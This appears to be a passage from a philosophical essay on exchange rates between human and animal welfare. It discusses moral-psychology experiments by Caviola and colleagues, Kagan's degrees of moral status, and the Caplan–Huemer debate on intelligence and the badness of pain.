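*Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) reports ten experiments, with 4,662 participants, that tested whether people think this way. In the first, 905 Americans read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals of some species. The only way to make a vaccine was to infect and kill 10 healthy ones. Each participant read about one species and rated the killing from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). They also gave the smallest number of lives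 saved that would justify killing 10, or answered that no number would.

| Species | Average rating | "Never right" | Median number that would justify killing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 50 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 |
| Chimpanzees | about 4.6 | 30% | 45 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 |

The paper prints 4.35 for chimpanzees, exactly the figure for dogs, but its other statistics imply about 4.6.

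A utilitarian about pigs would rate the killing close to 7, since it saves ten pigs for each one killed. Participants' average rating was 4.85, and a quarter said that saving any number of pigs could not justify the killing. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people apply constraints to animals too, and that the constraints weaken as people value the victims less.

The last column presumably leaves out people who answered "never", since they were a majority in the human group. Among the rest, the typical person wanted ten lives saved for each human killed and five for each pig, so their constraint against killing a human seems only about twice as strong. The bigger difference is in how many people answered "never".

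How the killing happens matters too. In a version of the trolley problem, people rated pushing a zebra off a footbridge to save five zebras as slightly worse than diverting a trolley onto one person to save five people. The average ratings were 3.95 and 4.19, where lower means worse.

Another experiment compared people, animals and objects. The average rating was 3.28 for killing 10 people to save 100, 4.70 for killing 10 dogs or pigs, and 5.83 for destroying 10 paintings or chairs. Participants mostly disagreed that one human is less valuable than two, with an average rating of 2.35 out of 7. The average was 4.48 for pigs and 5.36 for chairs. Taken literally, the answer about humans would leave no reason to save two people rather than one. The participants were probably refusing to add up human lives, much as Raz's spouses refuse to price companionship.

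The difference also appeared in what people did. The researchers told 200 people on the Oxford campus that a laboratory planned painful research on either 50 young pigs or 50 infants, to help thousands of others of the same kind, and invited them to write arguments for a campaign against it. Of those told about infants, 38% wrote something, compared with 19% of those told about pigs. Both the plan and the campaign were fictional.

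Only one of the experiments put humans and animals on opposite sides. It asked 142 people about killing 10 individuals to save 100.

| Killed | Saved | "Right" | "Always wrong", whatever the number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pigs | 4.2% | 83.8% |
| Humans | Humans | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| Pigs | Pigs | 80.3% | 18.3% |
| Pigs | Humans | 85.9% | 14.8% |

Many of the 83.8% who refused to kill people to save any number of pigs were objecting to killing, which shows nothing about how they value pigs. Of all participants, 46.5% also refused to kill ten people to save any number of other people, and hardly anyone thinks that ten people matter more than a billion others. That leaves about 37% who would kill people to save enough other people, but would not do so for any number of pigs. Even some of those may not mean "never" literally, as the experiments on protected values showed. A better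 test of whether people think human lives always outweigh animal lives would ask whom to rescue when nobody has to kill.

### Degrees of moral status

Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) that moral status comes in degrees. On this view, animals count, but the same pain counts for less in a chicken than in a person because a chicken has less developed mental capacities. Kagan also thinks animals have rights against being harmed, though weaker ones than ours, which fits the experiments better than Nozick's slogan does.

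Moral status acts as a second multiplier on the exchange rate, alongside welfare range. Suppose a chicken's welfare range is a third of a human's and its status is a tenth. The same relative benefit then counts 1/3 × 1/10, or a thirtieth, as much when it goes to a chicken, so the rate is 30 chickens per human. With a status of a thousandth, the rate would be 3,000. It stays finite unless the chicken's status is zero. Kagan's hierarchy can therefore explain why people matter far more than chickens, but not why one person should matter more than any number of them.

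One objection to giving animals a lower moral status is that it counts the same capacities twice, since an animal's capacities already help to determine how much it can gain or lose. The objection has less force when the lower status is applied to pain. Being able to plan ahead does not make a burn hurt more, so the claim that a chicken's pain matters less than equal human pain is a separate one. It conflicts with Singer's principle of equal consideration and needs its own argument.

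If moral status rises with mental capacity, much more capable beings would also outrank us, and cleverer people would outrank less clever ones. Kagan suggests that in practice we should use only a few broad levels of status, with all persons on the same one. This avoids ranking people, but the differences in capacity that McMahan struggled to explain away remain.

### Human reason and a worm's pain

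Some critics of utilitarianism reject a common scale for human and animal pain because it could make almost all of morality about invertebrates. If invertebrates feel pain, there are so many of them that their pain would make up almost all of the total. A donor would then have to support research on worms and insects before anything else, and helping chickens would be a distraction.

These critics agree that a worm's pain is bad. But they also value knowledge, friendship and the use of reason, and they think no single unit can measure a person's reasoning, a friendship between two dogs and a worm's pain. Comparisons within one kind of good still make sense, so a charity that relieves more poverty is better than one that relieves less. But in their view, neither is better when the choice is between bed nets for children and campaigns against cages for hens. They think people should use practical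 wisdom and keep their efforts in proportion.

The obvious problem is that if knowledge and life have no common measure, someone who reads a newspaper while a child drowns nearby seems to do nothing wrong. The critics answer with the Golden Rule, as Finnis did about the chess game. The newspaper reader would want someone to save him if he were drowning, so he must save the child.

Koons's objection that the rule works only if one loss really is worse than the other applies here too. The rule also faces a problem whether or not it protects hens. If it does, a donor has duties both to a child and to a thousand hens, and imagining life as each of them does not show whom to help. If it does not, it is unclear why it protects infants, who cannot follow the rule either.

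The critics' appeal to proportion suggests that they do compare human and animal interests. They think it would be unreasonable to ignore factory farming, given its vast scale, and also unreasonable to neglect a sick relative in order to help shrimp. These judgements put rough limits on how much different goods are worth relative to each other. An exchange rate given as a wide range would fit these limits and still leave open many choices between children and hens, which is most of what the critics want.

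Incommensurability also does not imply that humans come first. If a child and a billion shrimp cannot be compared in value, a donor who gives everything to the shrimp makes no mistake. The critics accept this and object only to the claim that every other choice is wrong.

### One millisecond at a time

One argument against giving human lives lexical priority starts from the fact that saving a life only extends it. Suppose that rescuing a 40-year-old would add 50 years to their life, or about 1.58 trillion milliseconds. Now imagine 1.58 trillion switches, each of which can either add one millisecond to this person's life or spare an astronomically large number of shrimp from torture.

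If shrimp can suffer, sparing them seems better at each switch. But someone who spares them every time gives up the whole 50 years. So sparing some number of shrimp from torture matters more than saving a person's life. Supporters often state the conclusion about infinitely many shrimp, but the argument gives a finite number.

The argument assumes that the right choice at each switch doesn't depend on the other switches. This is a form of separability, the principle that the chain from broken ankles to sprains also relied on. Someone who believes in lexical priority can reject this assumption. Perhaps a single millisecond is worth almost nothing, but a period long enough to raise a child or finish a book is worth more than any number of shrimp. But then the right choice must begin to favor the person at some switch, even though that switch offers no more time than the one before it.

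A second version uses a small probability. Suppose a treatment has a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving somebody one more day of life, or about 86 billionths of a second on average. If human life has strict priority over animal suffering, giving this treatment is better than sparing a billion animals from lives of torture. Someone who accepts strict priority could avoid this result by ignoring very small chances, but this has the same drawbacks as Smith's theory. The arguments about risky drives and chains of similar cases also apply to shrimp.

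Some people go further and hold that no amount of animal suffering is as bad as any human suffering, however slight. They must then prefer curing one person's mild headache to ending all torture of animals, which few of them would accept. A more careful version sorts experiences into tiers. An experience that shapes a whole human life outranks everything a shrimp can feel, but missing a chocolate bar doesn't, so someone could give up the chocolate to spare the shrimp and still refuse to give up a person's life. This is much more plausible, but it still requires a point in Norcross's chain of harms where one harm outweighs any number of slightly lesser ones.

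These arguments all involve torture, so a person might accept them and still think that no number of painless shrimp deaths outweighs one human death. That view would be similar to McMahan's judgement about Old and the stray dogs. A chain of comparisons from pain to death would challenge it too, if death is even slightly bad for a shrimp.

### A million cows

The economist Bryan Caplan defends a finite but very high rate. In 2016 he debated factory farming with Michael Huemer, who thinks it is wrong because it causes immense pain for a minor benefit. Caplan replied that everyone does the same to insects. By one estimate, American cars kill more than 30 trillion of them a year, yet even animal activists do not drive 10% less to spare them. He concluded that causing great pain for a small gain can be acceptable if the victims have very low intelligence.

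Huemer doubted that insects suffer as cows do. He argued that even if a farm animal's pain were only a thousandth as bad as a human's, the meat industry would be as bad as torturing 50 million people in camps. Caplan thought a thousandth was too high. If cows gave people no enjoyment, he would sacrifice a million of them to save one being of normal human intelligence.

A rate of a million to one may not support Caplan's conclusion. Huemer's figures imply about 50 billion farm animals. If each animal's pain counts for a millionth of a human's, the industry is still as bad as torturing 50,000 people, and hardly anyone would accept that for cheaper meat. Caplan could give an even lower weight to chickens, which make up most farm animals, or say that his million was about killing cows and that their pain counts for even less than a millionth of a human's. But any finite rate leaves open whether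 enough animals could outweigh a human, because the number of animals can grow.

Huemer drew a graph of Caplan's view, with intelligence along the bottom and the badness of a given pain up the side. The line is almost flat from insects to cows, rises about a millionfold before it reaches the average human, then flattens again, so that Einstein's pain is no worse than the average person's. Huemer found this shape hard to believe, and suspiciously convenient because the jump comes just after the animals people like to eat. He compared it to a slave owner's theory that people's welfare suddenly matters less once their skin is darker than a suntanned European's.

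In *Yet Another Reply to Huemer on the Ethical Treatment of Animals*, Caplan accepted the graph as an accurate picture of his view. He added that humans may be so much more intelligent than cows that even a straight line would give similar results. He also denied that his view resembles the slave owner's, because he thinks mental traits affect moral value and physical traits do not.

His point about the straight line is good, because the shape of the graph depends on how we measure intelligence. David Friedman, commenting on Huemer's post, asked what it could mean to say that a human's IQ is a million times an ant's. If intelligence has only an ordinal scale, we can space the animals along the horizontal axis however we like. If we put the cow at 1, the average human at 1,000,000 and Einstein at 1,000,010, Caplan's curve becomes nearly straight. Huemer's complaint about the sudden jump therefore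 has little force by itself.

If the graph were a straight line, it would keep rising above the human level, and a being as far above us as we are above cows could torture us for trivial reasons. In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club Replies, Part 5*, Caplan denies holding any such view and points out that the graph he endorsed is flat above humans. But his only reason for thinking that extra intelligence stops mattering at about our level is that it seems right to him.

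The deeper disagreement is about whether intelligence affects how bad pain is. In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, Huemer compares Caplan's view to saying that pain is bad only if the sufferer can solve differential equations. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues similarly in *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs* that a person on fire is not reasoning about anything, so it is hard to see how the ability to reason makes the burning worse.

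Adelstein also objects that on Caplan's view we would have virtually no reason not to boil lobsters, even if they suffered 10,000 times as much as a boiled human would. This would be a fair objection to a rule that human interests always win, but a finite exchange rate takes the intensity of suffering into account. If a lobster's pain counted one millionth as much as equally intense human pain, the lobster's suffering here would be a hundredth as bad as the boiled human's, which is a strong reason not to boil it. Caplan would probably give lobsters a lower weight, but he would have to say how much lower.

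Huemer suggests that pains may be worse the more conscious they are, since a pain seems less bad when something distracts the sufferer. If less intelligent animals are less conscious in general, a cow's pain may be less bad than a similar human pain, though not a million times less. Caplan found it odd that cows would be less conscious of pain, because he would expect simple minds to concentrate on survival and clever ones to wander. If he is right, Huemer's theory gives no reason to discount cows' pain, and Caplan can't base his own discount on how much cows feel.

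Caplan answered the charge of bias by comparing it to the utilitarian claim that rich people are too biased to see that they must give away their surplus wealth. He wrote that he had tried to correct for bias and still concluded that animals barely matter. But the comparison does not help him much, since rich people may well be biased about giving away their wealth. Bias makes Caplan's intuition weaker evidence for his view without making the view false, and he offers little else to support it.

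### Humans with the capacities of animals

Some people have severe and permanent mental impairments that leave them with capacities no greater than those of a pig or a chimpanzee. If humans take priority over animals because of their capacities, these people apparently do not. Huemer adds in an excerpt on Econlib that babies are unintelligent too, so Caplan's view seems to permit torturing them for fun.

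Most people's judgements do not follow capacities so closely. Caviola and colleagues told 233 people about chimpanzees and about patients whose impairments left them less intelligent than the chimpanzees. Participants believed that the two could suffer about equally, but rated killing ten to save 100 more acceptable for chimpanzees (4.43 on average) than for patients (3.47). In another experiment, the patients were in a permanent vegetative state and could feel nothing, while the animals were happy puppies with an extreme capacity for pain. Participants said they would be more averse to harming the puppies, but rated killing the puppies more acceptable than killing the patients (3.80 against 3.10).

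Intelligence made some difference when species was held constant. Participants who read about imaginary aliens rated killing ten to save 100 at about 4.4 if the aliens acted on instinct and about 3.9 if they had language, culture and plans. Whether the aliens could feel pain made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with theories that base moral status on suffering, but participants may have struggled to imagine a thinking being that feels nothing.

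McMahan thinks no solution can save all our intuitions. He concludes that we should give severely impaired humans and animals with similar capacities roughly the same consideration. For pain, this means raising our concern for animals to the level we already have for people. For killing, it means giving animals more protection and relaxing some of the rules that protect the most impaired humans. He mentions the rule that forbids doctors to kill a baby born without most of its brain to use its organs.

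In a 2021 series of posts about Huemer's book *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, Caplan proposed a different rule. He thinks suffering matters much more in beings who will normally develop intelligence than in beings who never will, though probably less than in beings who are already intelligent. This rule protects babies, but it protects permanently impaired people only if "normally" refers to what is normal for humans. In that case, species, rather than Caplan's criterion of intelligence, determines how much their suffering matters.

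The best-known defence of treating profoundly disabled people as equals appeals to frustrated potential. Jeremy Waldron, in *One Another's Equals* (2017), recalls a talk in which Singer compared disabled people with healthy chimpanzees. A woman in the audience said that her profoundly disabled daughter was "a girl made for speech who can't speak". On this view, we can understand the daughter's situation only by seeing the potential that has not developed. She differs from a healthy chimpanzee because nothing has gone wrong for the chimpanzee.

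This shows that the girl has suffered a misfortune that the chimpanzee has not, which may be a reason to do more for her. It is less clear why that misfortune makes her pain worse than an equal pain in a chimpanzee. McMahan tests the idea by imagining that scientists discover ten years of intensive training could give any dog the mind of a four-year-old child. The trained dogs would deserve respect, but he does not think we would have wronged all earlier dogs by denying them that respect. He concludes that a being can have the potential for worth without having worth.

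A defender can answer that the dogs' potential is different, since a dog that never receives the training is still a normal dog, whereas the girl who cannot speak lacks an ability that humans normally have. This answer protects the girl by appealing to what is normal for her species, which would be unfair to a chimpanzee who somehow learned to reason as well as a person, unless individual capacities could also raise a being's status. A defender could accept both routes to high status, but the argument would still explain only why the girl counts as much as other people, not how many chimpanzees would count as much as one person.
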